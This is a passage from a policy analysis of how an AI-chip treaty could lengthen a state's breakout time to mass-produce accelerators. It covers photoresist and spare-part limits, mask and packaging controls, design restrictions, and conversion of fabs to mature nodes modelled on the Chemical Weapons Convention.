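| Scanner parts | ASML and its suppliers, including Zeiss for optics | Years, if clean and dry | Output falls gradually as parts fail |
| Photoresist | Four Japanese firms | About 6 to 12 months, chilled | Patterning stops once the stock is gone |
| Process gases | Many firms, depending on the gas | Often a year or more in sealed cylinders | Each step that needs the gas stops |
| Polishing slurry and pads | Mostly American and Japanese firms | About 6 to 12 months for slurry, longer for pads | Output stops within days |
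| Photomasks | Chipmakers' own mask shops and a few specialist firms | Years, with cleaning | Existing products continue, but new ones can't start |

The collector, the mirror that gathers light from the tin plasma in an EUV scanner, is one of the parts that wear out. Tin slowly coats it, so the fab has to replace it periodically. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 investigation by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, identifies Zeiss as ASML's sole supplier of collectors and other critical optics.

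Photoresist comes from almost as few places. Four Japanese firms held 72.5% of the world market in 2021, according to figures cited by the Taiwanese news site LTN (2026) in *反制中國稀土武器 日本有王牌？*. China depends almost entirely on Japan for the resist for its most capable DUV scanners, and makes about 5% of what it needs for the previous generation of DUV machines.

A fab can't easily switch to another supplier's resist. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production* reports that suppliers must reformulate resist for each new process node, which takes hundreds of test cycles with the chipmaker. When JSR shipped samples to Taiwan from plants abroad, transport alone added weeks to each development cycle.

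Resist would be easy to hide, however. If each layer takes two millilitres of resist, a fab that starts 2,500 wafers a month and patterns 80 layers on each uses only 400 litres a month. One refrigerated lorry could carry a six-month supply. Inspectors could look for hoarding by comparing suppliers' deliveries with the number of wafers started, and any resist they missed would expire within about a year. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also suggests restricting silicon wafers. Wafers are easier to count than resist, but they keep longer, so a hidden store would remain useful.

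### How masks are made and checked

Masks for DUV scanners are quartz plates with a patterned film that blocks or weakens the light, while masks for EUV are mirrors with a patterned film that absorbs it. A mask shop makes one in five steps:

1. Software takes the pattern for one exposure from the finished chip design and adjusts its shapes to compensate for distortion in the scanner.
2. An electron-beam writer draws the pattern in resist on a blank plate.
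3. Technicians develop the resist and etch the film below.
4. An inspection machine searches for defects, and technicians repair those they can.
5. Technicians clean the mask and usually cover it with a thin transparent membrane that keeps dust out of focus.

Writing a dense mask takes roughly half a day or more, and the whole process of making one takes from days to several weeks. A five-nanometre chip may need 80 masks or more, but the mask shop can work on many at once. The fab can also start processing wafers before it has the full set. At ECIA's pace of 1 to 1.5 days per layer, it won't need the last of 80 masks until almost three months after it starts. The base case's two months for masks and qualification are therefore plausible even if the full set takes four months, provided that the masks work first time. If the first finished dies reveal a design error, the fab must get new masks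 for the affected layers and process new wafers.

If getting usable masks and qualifying the line took eight months instead of two, T in the base case would rise from 8.3 to 14.3 months. But a government could hide that wait from the other parties by making the masks secretly before it withdrew, so inspectors need access to mask shops as well as fabs.

*Technical Requirements* suggests inspecting fabs to ensure that they make only authorised designs. Inspectors could check this from the masks before any wafer enters production. A scanner exposes an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, or 858 mm². An 814 mm² accelerator die nearly fills that area, while about eight phone processors fit into it. A deliberately blurred picture of the mask would show whether it has one large pattern or several identical small ones, without revealing how the fab prints a transistor. Some lawful server processors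 are also large, so inspectors would need to look more closely at any mask with one large pattern. A designer could also build an accelerator from several small dies to get past the check with the blurred picture.

Inspectors could record the serial number of every approved mask and compare the list with the scanners' logs, which show the mask used for each exposure. A fab permitted to make only phone processors would have no reason to own an accelerator mask. If a fab is permitted to make accelerators, inspectors could keep its accelerator masks in a vault and release them for each approved production run.

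After withdrawal, the government could seize the mask vault. Keeping a few masks from each set abroad would help, because a chip can't be finished without the mask for every layer. But a country with an advanced mask shop and the design file could redraw the missing masks within weeks. To delay breakout longer than that, the treaty would have to restrict mask writers, the machines that draw the masks. Advanced models come mainly from two firms, IMS in Austria and NuFlare in Japan.

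Importing photomasks for phone chips would disrupt production less than importing all photoresist, because masks last for years and a fab needs new ones only when the design changes. However, the foreign mask shop would see each new design, which phone companies may refuse to accept.

### How far six months of inputs go

Suppose the treaty lets the base-case fab hold enough inputs for six months of production, and foreign suppliers stop deliveries on the day its government decides to break out. During the first two months, engineers prepare the line for accelerators, and the fab spends two months' worth of inputs on test wafers and phone processors. The rest allows four months of accelerator wafer starts:

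Uncut fab: 4 × 440,000 = 1,760,000 dies

Fab cut to a quarter: 4 × 110,000 = 440,000 dies

With the input limit alone, the uncut fab still reaches the breakout quantity of one million, and T stays at 8.3 months. The capacity cap alone would raise T to 15.1 months. With both limits, the smaller fab never reaches one million.

The table shows how many months of inputs a fab would need to make a million accelerators. The figures in the last column apply if the government stops phone production at once and saves all the inputs for accelerators.

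| Share of tools left | Inputs needed if preparation uses two months' worth | Inputs needed if preparation uses none |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.3 months | 2.3 months |
| Half | 6.5 months | 4.5 months |
| A quarter | 11.1 months | 9.1 months |
| A tenth | 24.7 months | 22.7 months |

A six-month limit works if the fab has a quarter of its tools, but with half, it works only if the government wastes inputs during preparation. Even with a quarter, the limit should be set as a number of wafers, because six months of inputs at the fab's old rate of 10,000 wafers a month would last 24 months at 2,500 a month. After two months of preparation, the fab could still make 2.4 million dies.

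A stock of finished accelerators can also defeat the limit. If the country already had 560,000, the smaller fab's 440,000 would bring the total to a million in month 10.

The calculation assumes that the fab sets aside enough supplies to finish every wafer it starts. If the resist instead expires at the end of month six, only wafers started in the first month after preparation would be finished in time, because processing takes three months. They would provide 440,000 dies in the uncut fab and 110,000 in the smaller one, so neither would reach a million. But the expiry date only marks how long the resist's quality is guaranteed, so a government in a hurry could use old resist and accept a lower yield.

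Spare parts run out less predictably. Suppose that, without them, accelerator output falls by 10% every month after the first. T then rises from 8.3 to 8.5 months in the uncut fab, but from 15.1 to 28.8 months in the smaller one. If output falls by 12% a month, the smaller fab never makes a million accelerators. A government that had seized sealed scanners could slow the decline by stripping them for parts. A manufacturer might also be able to disable its machines remotely, which is a separate form of leverage.

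### What servicing bans have done to Chinese fabs

American export controls are a partial test of what happens when a fab loses support, because they bar Americans from servicing equipment in China's advanced fabs without a licence. This stops the three large American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may still service tools there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

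The House Select Committee on the CCP found in 2025 that no ally had a comparable ban on services. One of seven repair centres that ASML highlighted in its 2024 annual report is in China, and news reports described major upgrades to the one in Beijing. ASML had also applied for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to two restricted Chinese chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn. None of the applications the Committee reviewed had been approved, but ASML could supply most of what it sells from the Netherlands without an American licence.

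A 2026 follow-up by the House Select Committee on the CCP cites a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML scanners with second-hand components and outside engineers. The upgrades were enough to sustain seven-nanometre production of phone and AI chips. American officials can do little to check where the tools are, because they need China's permission for each visit. Visits can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security staff escort the officials.

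Components are easier to obtain than complete machines. According to TrendForce's *Trump's AI Action Plan Launches*, the White House acknowledged in July 2025 that export controls still did not cover many sub-systems of chipmaking tools. Some restricted components also get past the controls. Potkin reports that China's EUV prototype uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, although Canon said it was unaware of this and Nikon declined to comment.

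Chinese firms have also bought far more scanners than before. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that puts the DUV machines in Chinese fabs at 340 or more, over twice as many as when 2024 began. The Select Committee found that Chinese orders for one older ASML model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Buyers said they wanted these machines for less advanced chips, but any surplus machines could also supply parts.

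SMIC's N+3 process reached the market in late 2025, years after the American servicing ban began. That shows a fab can survive losing some suppliers, but not how long it would last without any. PC Gamer's *The US seeks not just to block China's access* quotes Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saying that ending service would "inexorably degrade" the equipment's capabilities. Over several years, this could matter a great deal to a commercial chipmaker, but a government that needs only ten months of production might finish before the decline became serious. A treaty should therefore rely more on limiting chemicals than on limiting parts.

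A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would bring allied toolmakers closer to the American rules. As introduced in April 2026, it would have made officials presume against granting licences for servicing, spare parts and technical support at SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that more than 300 DUV machines could lose maintenance and software updates, and that the Dutch government wants the bill withdrawn.

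Lawmakers have since softened the bill, which would now require companies to get American permission to service restricted tools instead of banning servicing outright. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the measure in the annual defence bill, which was about to be released and has passed every year for half a century. The measure was not yet law, so its effect on Chinese fabs remains a forecast.

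### Safety stocks, coercion and substitutes

Phone processors and accelerators need the same kinds of resist, gas and slurry, so a limit on these inputs affects both. Fabs keep reserves because a fire or earthquake at one chemical plant can stop chip production on another continent. If the government stopped phone production immediately, the uncut base-case fab could make a million accelerators from 2.3 months of reserves, so the treaty would have to keep its reserves below that level. That may be too little for a fab whose supplier needs longer to rebuild. With a quarter of the tools, the same fab could keep nine months of inputs and still make only 990,000 accelerator dies. The treaty can therefore allow larger reserves for a party that accepts a low cap on capacity.

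Small reserves also give supplier countries power over the fab in disputes unrelated to AI. Relations between China and Japan worsened after the Japanese prime minister suggested in November 2025 that Japan's military might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. By January 2026 China was restricting exports of rare earths to Japan, according to LTN. The press had reported that Japan was considering limits on photoresist in return, but a government spokesman said he knew of no such change.

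In September, China began demanding deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to form films on wafers. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that China accused the exporters of dumping, and that Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade that fabs need. China also has leverage as a supplier. *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) describes recent constraints on the supply of tungsten-based materials for chipmaking.

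A treaty could require suppliers to keep delivering unless a party withdrew or the treaty body found a serious breach. The fab's reserve would have to last until the treaty body settled any dispute over a missed delivery. The suppliers would also have to agree in advance to all stop deliveries after a withdrawal, because even one that kept selling could undo the limit.

Scher and Thiergart propose shared export controls on AI chips and their major components, but doubt that such agreements can hold if a country later decides to break them. Consumables are a better target than chips in that case, because most photoresist delivered before the country withdraws expires within a year, while accelerators stay useful for years.

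The longer a treaty lasts, the more inputs a country may learn to make for itself. The brokerage Bernstein, cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China grew from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* cites a Nikkei report that Japan's five largest toolmakers' combined sales to China fell for the first time, which Nikkei attributed to Beijing's support for domestic suppliers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in calling the controls a failure, but both sources describe a shift toward Chinese suppliers.

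Photoresist is changing more slowly. Shanghai Sinyang began developing resist in about 2016, and ten years later it had some sales for older DUV machines but posed no threat to Japanese firms at the leading edge, according to *フォトレジストに露光装置* in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai (2026). The chairman of another Chinese supplier, Xuzhou B&C Chemical, told reporters that the company hoped to mass-produce several resists for advanced processes within five years.

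It is hard to say how much of this the export controls caused. China set targets for making its own scanners in 2015, long before the main restrictions, and the Select Committee argues that tighter limits won't change China's goals. A total ban on servicing could still speed up the work. A lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times expects that such a ban would hand ASML's installed machines to its Chinese rival Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the scanners apart. A treaty that limited stocks but guaranteed deliveries would give chipmakers less reason to change suppliers than an embargo does, though a government planning to break out would pay for substitutes anyway.

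A country would have to replace every input that it couldn't stockpile or smuggle to escape a limit on inputs. A fab with domestic gases, slurry and spare parts still stops when it runs out of photoresist. The treaty body would therefore need to review each year which essential inputs a country still imports, and concentrate its inspectors on the ones that spoil soonest.

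## Limits on packaging and chip design inside the country

Before a government withdraws from a treaty, its fabs can stockpile photoresist but not a production step that the country lacks. Advanced packaging is a good step to withhold because phone processors don't need the kind that joins logic to HBM, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC's version at a comparable scale or yield. A treaty could let a country make logic dies but require it to send them abroad for packaging, or let it package accelerators at home only up to a cap. It could also restrict accelerator design, although design files are much harder to inspect than factories.

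### How dies and memory become an accelerator

TSMC's process is called CoWoS, for chip on wafer on substrate. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, describe the main version, which has five stages:

1. A fab etches deep holes into a blank silicon wafer and fills them with copper.
2. It adds layers of fine wiring on top. This produces the interposer, which has no transistors and only carries signals and power.
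3. Machines called bonders place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder that joins them.
4. Other machines seal the dies in resin and grind the wafer down to about a tenth of a millimetre, which exposes the copper from below.
5. A saw cuts the wafer into modules, and bonders attach each one to a substrate, the small board that connects it to the server.

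The first two stages use the same kinds of lithography, etching, deposition and polishing machines as a fab. Leading chipmakers therefore tend to do this packaging themselves, while specialist packaging firms have to buy interposers from a foundry. In bonding, according to SemiWiki, the connections are about 40 micrometres apart and the dies must line up to within a micrometre.

A packaging plant must be large to keep up with a fab. If each interposer measures 1,600 mm², about twice the area of the H100's logic die, the approximation used earlier for dies gives 27 interposers per wafer. Packaging 440,000 accelerators a month would then take about 16,300 interposer wafers, more than the 10,000 logic wafers that supplied the dies. Although the base-case fab is small by world standards, packaging everything it made would take almost a quarter of the packaging capacity TSMC had at the end of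 2025.

Packaging plants are quicker to build than fabs. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground in Peoria, Arizona, in October 2025. It expects to complete the first factory in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, about 27 months after construction began, according to *Amkor breaks ground on Arizona advanced packaging campus* (Tom's Hardware). TSMC's first Arizona fab was still increasing its output in July 2026 after five years of construction, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

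A packaging line takes even less time to set up if the building is already finished. In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) reported that TSMC had begun installing equipment in one part of its packaging site in Chiayi, Taiwan, for production in 2026. Another part would get its equipment in 2026 and start mass production in 2027. TSMC, the most experienced company in the business, therefore seems able to go from installation to production in about a year.

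### From Arizona to Taiwan and back

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators already have their logic dies made in the United States and packaged abroad, for commercial reasons. TSMC's Arizona fab makes the dies in volume, but in July 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reported that all of them still went to Taiwan for packaging. Later that month, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported the same for the first Arizona-made dies of a newer Blackwell model. No American plant made or packaged high-bandwidth memory either, and the substrates came mainly from Japan and Taiwan.

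The United States does have other advanced packaging. Intel packages its own stacked processors at scale in New Mexico, and Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than three million accelerators in 2028, or about 250,000 a month. If the base-case country could requisition a plant of that size, T would be only 10 months.

Several companies plan to close the gap in Nvidia's supply chain:

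| American plant | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Amkor, Arizona, first factory | Production in early 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana, HBM packaging | Production in the second half of 2028 |
| TSMC, Arizona, first packaging plant | Opening by 2029 |
| Amkor, Arizona, second phase | Construction complete by the end of 2029 |

TSMC plans to open a chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029 (Reuters, *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029*, 2026). Construction had begun by April 2026, according to UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona and announced in July 2026 that it intends to build more.

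Amkor announced its second phase in September 2026, after customers had committed to more cleanroom space than the 33,000 m² in the first. The new phase adds 60,000 m² and raises the planned investment to $12 billion. In late October, KJZZ's *Semiconductor growth like Amkor expansion is 'transformative' for Phoenix, expert says* (2026) still gave the end of 2029 as the completion date. Stanciuc's *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (2026) reports that Nvidia is paying for part of the expansion in advance.

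Chip production in Arizona shows that a country can ship dies abroad for packaging on a commercial scale. But the American government is subsidising Amkor's campus with roughly $400 million to reduce its dependence on foreign packaging, and a treaty would require governments to accept that dependence permanently. They would probably want guaranteed deliveries of packaged chips, as they would for imported photoresist.

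### A cap of 50,000 accelerators a month

Suppose the treaty lets the base-case country install enough packaging equipment for 50,000 accelerators a month. The fab can still make 440,000 dies, but packaging now sets R:

T = 6 + 1,000,000 / 50,000 = 6 + 20 = 26 months

Without the cap, T was 8.3 months. A country already making accelerators when it withdrew would avoid the initial delay and need 20 months.

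These figures assume that the country builds no more packaging lines. The table shows what happens if it starts building a new line on the day it decides to break out, which raises its total packaging capacity to 440,000 a month once the line is finished. Unpackaged dies and matching memory accumulate during construction.

| Month in which the new line starts delivering | T with the cap | T with no packaging at home before breakout |
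|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13.6 months | 14.3 months |
| 18 | 18.9 months | 20.3 months |
| 24 | 24.2 months | 26.3 months |
| 27 | 26.0 months | 29.3 months |

On Amkor's schedule, a new plant would open a month too late to help. If the country already has a suitable building, opening a packaging line there may take only a year, and the cap would add only about five months. A government planning to break out could build one in advance for some permitted product, so the treaty should restrict spare cleanrooms as well as packaging machines. Banning domestic packaging would add at most 3.3 months to what the cap achieves, because a new line of this size would open that one month late and then package a million accelerators in 2.3 months.

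TSMC's expansion shows how fast packaging capacity can grow. In 2024 and 2025, its monthly capacity rose by an average of about 2,300 wafers each month. At 27 accelerators per wafer, each of those increases could package about 62,000 accelerators a month, more than the entire cap. A country without TSMC's experience would expand much more slowly, particularly if foreign toolmakers stopped deliveries.

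Bonders are also harder to control than scanners. According to an older analysis by SemiAnalysis, one advanced type places 500 to 1,000 dies an hour and costs about $1.25 million. An accelerator with one logic die and five HBM stacks needs six placements on the interposer, so one machine running at 500 dies an hour with 84% uptime could place the dies for 50,000 accelerators a month. That is a theoretical limit, since large dies take longer to place and each package needs further bonding, but it suggests that a few hidden bonders could defeat a cap that counted only bonders.

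Inspectors should therefore also count the equipment that makes interposers, and limit stocks of substrates if the country imports them. Even so, a fab that makes phone chips could switch some of its older scanners to making interposers after the country withdraws from the treaty.

Sending dies abroad also moves some of the risk to the country that packages them. Packaging and final tests take about eight weeks, so a plant that finishes 440,000 accelerators a month has dies and memory for about 800,000 on site. A government that seized the plant could have most of a breakout quantity within two months. Dividing the work among several countries would reduce this risk, as would the limits on stocks of dies and HBM.

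### Simpler packages

A country short of advanced packaging could make accelerators that don't need it. Nvidia's L40S data-centre processor, for example, uses ordinary graphics memory soldered to the board around the chip. Its memory bandwidth is about a quarter of the H100's.

Suppose the base-case country packages 50,000 full accelerators a month and puts its other 390,000 dies into simple packages. If each simple accelerator is worth a quarter of a full one, monthly output equals 147,500 full accelerators, and T falls from 26 months to 12.8. If each is worth a tenth, T is 17.2 months. The right value depends on how much memory bandwidth the work needs. Simple accelerators can therefore cancel more than half of the time a packaging limit adds, unless the treaty also covers large processors without HBM.

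The treaty would also need to define advanced packaging carefully. UDN mentions InFO, another advanced package that TSMC makes in large numbers for Apple, so a ban on all advanced packaging would affect phones. A ban on interposers alone would be too narrow. In Chip Scale Review (2025), the packaging engineer John Lau describes a trend towards stacking HBM on top of the processor and attaching both directly to the substrate, with no interposer. A more durable rule would cover any package that joins a logic die to stacked memory, however they are connected.

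### What a finished design saves

A die's memory connections are part of its design, so a die made for HBM can't use graphics memory. The country needs a finished design for the accelerator it wants to make. The base case assumes that it has one, which may overestimate a country that has only made phone processors.

Designers begin with a description of what the circuit should do and test it in simulation. They then use specialised software to place and wire billions of transistors according to the fab's rules, producing the layout file that a mask shop needs. The description can move from one fab to another, but the layout can't, because each process has its own rules and library of standard circuits. A stolen layout for TSMC's process would still save a rival fab much of the work.

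The delays in this table are invented. They apply to a case where design starts on the day the country decides to break out and nothing else can begin until the design is finished.

| What the country has | Added delay | T |
|---|---|---|
| A proven layout for its own fab | None | 8.3 months |
| An untested layout with one serious error | 5 months | 13.3 months |
| A complete design for another fab | 9 months | 17.3 months |
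| No accelerator design | 24 months | 32.3 months |

The five months for correcting an error include one to make new masks and four to process and package another batch. In practice, a country could do most of the design work in secret before it withdrew, leaving only the risk of delay from an error. Any remaining design work would overlap with other preparations, such as building a packaging line.

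### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict chip design and chipmaking research. Article VIII lists "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the design of "more performant or more efficient AI chips". A division of the treaty's technical body would classify each activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to review. They would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, teach or publish it.

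The article mainly aims to protect verification. More efficient chips need less electricity for the same work, so a data centre using them would be easier to hide. The article also aims to prevent new ways of making chips outside the supply chain that inspectors monitor.

The same restrictions would protect a packaging cap. Suppose the cap counts accelerators and new designs raise performance by an average of 30% a year. After five years, 50,000 accelerators would perform as well as about 186,000 of the original ones, and T would fall from 26 months to 11.4. Setting the cap in H100-equivalents would also prevent this, but the country would have to scrap packaging equipment every time its designs improved.

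Article VIII does little to restrict existing designs. A country that adapted an old accelerator design for its phone-chip fab would not be designing a more powerful or efficient chip, unless the treaty compared the result with the country's own earlier products. The draft also leaves room for argument because it covers only research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification. The version on the website If Anyone Builds It has no such condition for chip design. Neither version mentions packaging, although a new way of joining dies might count as an advance in making chip components.

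A rule meant to lengthen breakout would have to cover ordinary engineering as well as research. It could require companies to register every accelerator design and its intended fab, and forbid anyone to lay out such a design for a fab that isn't permitted to make accelerators.

### Why design is harder to control than packaging

Inspectors can count bonding machines and compare the dies that leave a country with the accelerators that return. Chip designs are harder to track, because a layout file can be copied onto a few portable drives. The engineers and software that produce these files also design lawful phone processors. Scher and colleagues cite American controls on encryption, which the United States treated as a defence article until 1996. The precedent is discouraging, because the encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991.

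Article IX of the draft would support the research limits with interviews, checks on where former researchers work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI hardware companies have around a million employees, of whom perhaps only a few thousand are crucial researchers. They suggest monitoring the companies, which would cost less than monitoring individuals. This may be enough to slow work on the best new chips, but many more engineers are able to adapt an existing design, and a government could move some of them to an office that inspectors don't know about.

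A treaty also can't take back the designs that companies already have. Nvidia and Huawei would keep complete design files for several generations of accelerators, and their governments could demand them on the day of withdrawal. Design restrictions would therefore delay breakout most in a country with a good fab but no accelerator designers of its own, unless it could steal or buy a design that suited its fab's process.

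A fab can't be sure that a stolen or secretly prepared design works until it has tested the design on real wafers. Inspectors are more likely to catch that test than to find the designers, because accelerator masks would look out of place in a fab that makes phone chips, though they might still miss a few test wafers. If the fab is allowed to make accelerators, inspectors have no separate test to catch, because each lawful production run already shows that the design works.

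## Converting declared fabs to monitored mature-node production

A treaty could require a declared fab to convert to a mature node, an older process generation of about 28 nm and above, so that it has no lawful run of advanced chips in which to test an accelerator design. The fab would keep its building, its staff and many of its tools, but it would make chips for cars, power equipment and industrial machines, and inspectors would keep visiting. Conversion would cost less than closing the plant. It is stricter than the fallback ban on new AI chips in the notes on If Anyone Builds It, which would let the base-case fab make phone processors.

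Suppose the base-case fab gives up its advanced tools. After deciding to break out, the government needs 12 months to obtain and install replacements, two to get the five-nanometre process working again, and four to process the first wafers and package the dies. Full output then resumes:

T = 18 + 1,000,000 / 440,000 = 18 + 2.3 = 20.3 months

Conversion adds 12 months to breakout time, whatever the breakout quantity. For a million accelerators, it raises breakout time from 8.3 months to 20.3, or to 23.2 if output climbs to its full rate over six months instead of resuming at once. Permanently removing three quarters of the fab's tools adds only 6.8 months for a million accelerators, but it adds more than conversion once the quantity exceeds about 1.8 million.

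These gains depend on changing the equipment. If a fab changes only its product, by loading 28 nm photomasks and recipes on a line that keeps its EUV scanners, engineers can reverse the change almost as easily as they made it. The table shows the difference, using the 13 months from the earlier sealed-storage example and an invented figure of 60 months.

| What the fab changes | Months to first accelerators | T in months |
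|---|---|---|
| Product only | 6 | 8.3 |
| Equipment, with the advanced tools in sealed storage | 13 | 15.3 |
| Equipment, with replacements available abroad | 18 | 20.3 |
| Equipment, with replacements that the country must develop itself | 60 | 62.3 |

Iran's Fordow plant was closer to a change of product. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement it was to become a research centre, but Iran Watch notes that 348 of the centrifuges left there could still run to make stable isotopes. In November 2019, Iran announced that it would resume enriching uranium at Fordow, and it did so within days.

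### Which tools stay

Standard 28 nm chips have flat transistors, while 5 nm chips have fins and much finer wiring. Both are made by depositing films, etching, cleaning and polishing, so much of the fab's equipment can make either. The division below is approximate because each manufacturer builds its process differently.

| Tool group | Useful at 28 nm | Surplus after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Dry DUV scanners and some immersion scanners | EUV scanners and the other immersion scanners |
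| Deposition | Furnaces and machines for common insulating and metal films | Machines for materials used only in the finest wiring |
| Etching | General plasma etchers | Etchers that remove material almost one atomic layer at a time |
| Cleaning | Most wafer washers | Dryers that keep tall, narrow structures from collapsing |
| Implantation and polishing | Nearly every type | Few types, but many spare machines |
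| Inspection | Optical machines for larger defects | Machines for EUV masks and the smallest defects |

To return to making advanced logic chips, the fab would need every tool type in the last column that its process depends on, plus EUV masks and photoresist. A single missing type would stop production, so the return would take as long as the slowest replacement, which for most countries would be the EUV scanner.

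Many of the remaining tools would also be surplus. If a 5 nm wafer has 80 patterned layers and a 28 nm wafer has 40, the fab could start 10,000 mature wafers a month with about half its etching and cleaning machines. The owner would probably prefer to keep them all and start 20,000. Removing the spare half would halve the fab's output after a breakout and raise T from 20.3 months to 22.5. That 2.2-month gain is modest compared with the 12 months that depend on the advanced tools, so inspectors should first confirm that all the advanced tools are gone.

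Neither of the OECD's two main commercial data providers divides a fab's wafer capacity by process technology, such as logic or power management, so the parties' tool declarations would also have to list the processes that each machine can run.

### Fabs that have changed products

Companies have converted large fabs for commercial reasons. The times and sums in the table measure different things, so they are only a rough guide to what a treaty would require.

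| Fab | Change | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehi, Utah | From Micron's 3D XPoint memory to Texas Instruments' analogue and embedded chips, starting at 45 and 65 nm | Just over a year from completed purchase to first production, in December 2022 | $900 million for the fab |
| East Fishkill, New York | From GlobalFoundries' chips, including 14 nm processors for IBM, to onsemi's power and analogue chips | Almost four years from agreement to full handover, in 2023 | $430 million for the fab |
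| Dalian, China | From Intel's 65 nm chipsets to its flash memory | About a year from announcement to first production, in 2016 | Up to $5.5 billion over several years |

The Lehi handover is the closest to what a treaty would require. Texas Instruments took over the building and offered jobs to Micron's staff, while Micron kept or sold other tools and assets worth about $600 million. Without those tools, Texas Instruments could not simply have restarted Micron's memory line. The East Fishkill handover took much longer, but mainly because GlobalFoundries kept producing there while it moved its own products elsewhere. A treaty could therefore reasonably allow a year or two for conversion to a mature node.

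Breakout requires the opposite change, for which there is less evidence. Dalian's conversion shows how expensive new equipment can be, but it was for flash memory rather than advanced logic. TSMC's plan to refit part of a fab for three-nanometre wafers within a year suggests that an experienced company with willing suppliers could produce its first accelerators in 18 months. A government that had just left a treaty would probably have neither. A country that can't make EUV scanners seems likely to need more than 18 months unless it has hidden some or can still buy them.

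### How chemical weapons plants became civilian ones

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-developed rules for conversion. It normally required states to destroy their weapons plants, but *Article V*, its article on production facilities (copy from the Federation of American Scientists), let a state ask to keep one for peaceful use "in exceptional cases of compelling need". The converted plant had to be "not more capable of being reconverted" into a weapons plant than any other civilian facility that did not handle the most dangerous chemicals.

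The convention is run by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its verification rules, as published by the OPCW, set out the procedure:

1. The state explains why it needs the plant, which equipment it will use, and how it will prevent any standby capability to make weapons.
2. Inspectors visit within 90 days, and the organisation's director-general recommends conditions.
3. The conference of member states decides on the request. If any member objects, interested states have up to 90 days to look for a solution.
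4. The state and the organisation sign an agreement on the plant's permitted use and inspection before any conversion begins.
5. The state destroys all specialised equipment and removes the features that distinguish the buildings from ordinary civilian ones.

Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, specialised equipment includes the main production train, such as reactors and machines for separating or purifying chemicals. A state could not satisfy the rules by washing out the reactor and filling it with something harmless. The converted plant also could not make, process or consume chemicals on the convention's two most restricted lists, and it needed special permission for other work with highly toxic chemicals.

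For ten years after conversion, inspectors could enter at any time, watch all activities, and take samples from anywhere in the plant. The state had to report on its activities every year. The organisation's Executive Council then decided what further checks to make.

Fourteen states declared 97 chemical weapons production plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted only 23, according to the OPCW (2024). One approved conversion request was for the Khimprom plant in Volgograd (OPCW, *Request from the Russian Federation for Conversion*, 1999). States had finished all the destruction and conversion by the end of 2018, according to the United Nations, more than two decades after the convention took effect. Some of the delay came from states that joined late.

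Inspections can continue long after a plant has been converted. India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, says seven of the 23 converted plants remain under monitoring. But the right to inspect doesn't guarantee access. In 2023 the OPCW planned four inspections of converted plants in Libya and Iraq and could carry out none of them because of the security situation.

### Applying the same test to a fab

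By the convention's standard, the base-case fab should be no easier to convert to accelerator production than a fab that had made 28 nm chips from the start. Removing the advanced tools would achieve most of this, but the building would still be better prepared for EUV scanners than an ordinary mature fab. The scanners need strong floors, heavy lifting equipment, a hydrogen supply, and space below the cleanroom for the laser. A treaty could require the owner to remove the cranes and gas lines and fill the laser rooms with other equipment, but the floors would have to stay.

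The word "specialised" is harder to apply to a fab, because the EUV scanners in the base-case fab have only ever printed phone processors, while a reactor for nerve agent had a forbidden purpose. The treaty would have to list surplus tools by what they can do, and update the list as toolmakers introduced new models. It would also have to use conversion much more widely than the convention did, because the world needs far more from fabs than it needed from former weapons plants.

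Verification would be simpler than under a ceiling on the process node. If the fab may make only flat transistors, a single fin in a sample reveals a violation, and an EUV mask or a bottle of EUV photoresist would have no lawful use there. Engineers could design the accelerator in secret, but it would be very difficult to hide the installation of an EUV scanner from inspectors, so a government would probably have to withdraw from the treaty before starting most of the 18 months' work needed for a breakout.

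These advantages last only as long as the inspections. The convention's ten years of access are therefore a much better model than the draft by Scher and colleagues, which lets inspectors leave a repurposed plant. A fab should probably stay under inspection as long as anyone could sell it advanced tools.

### The immersion scanners left behind

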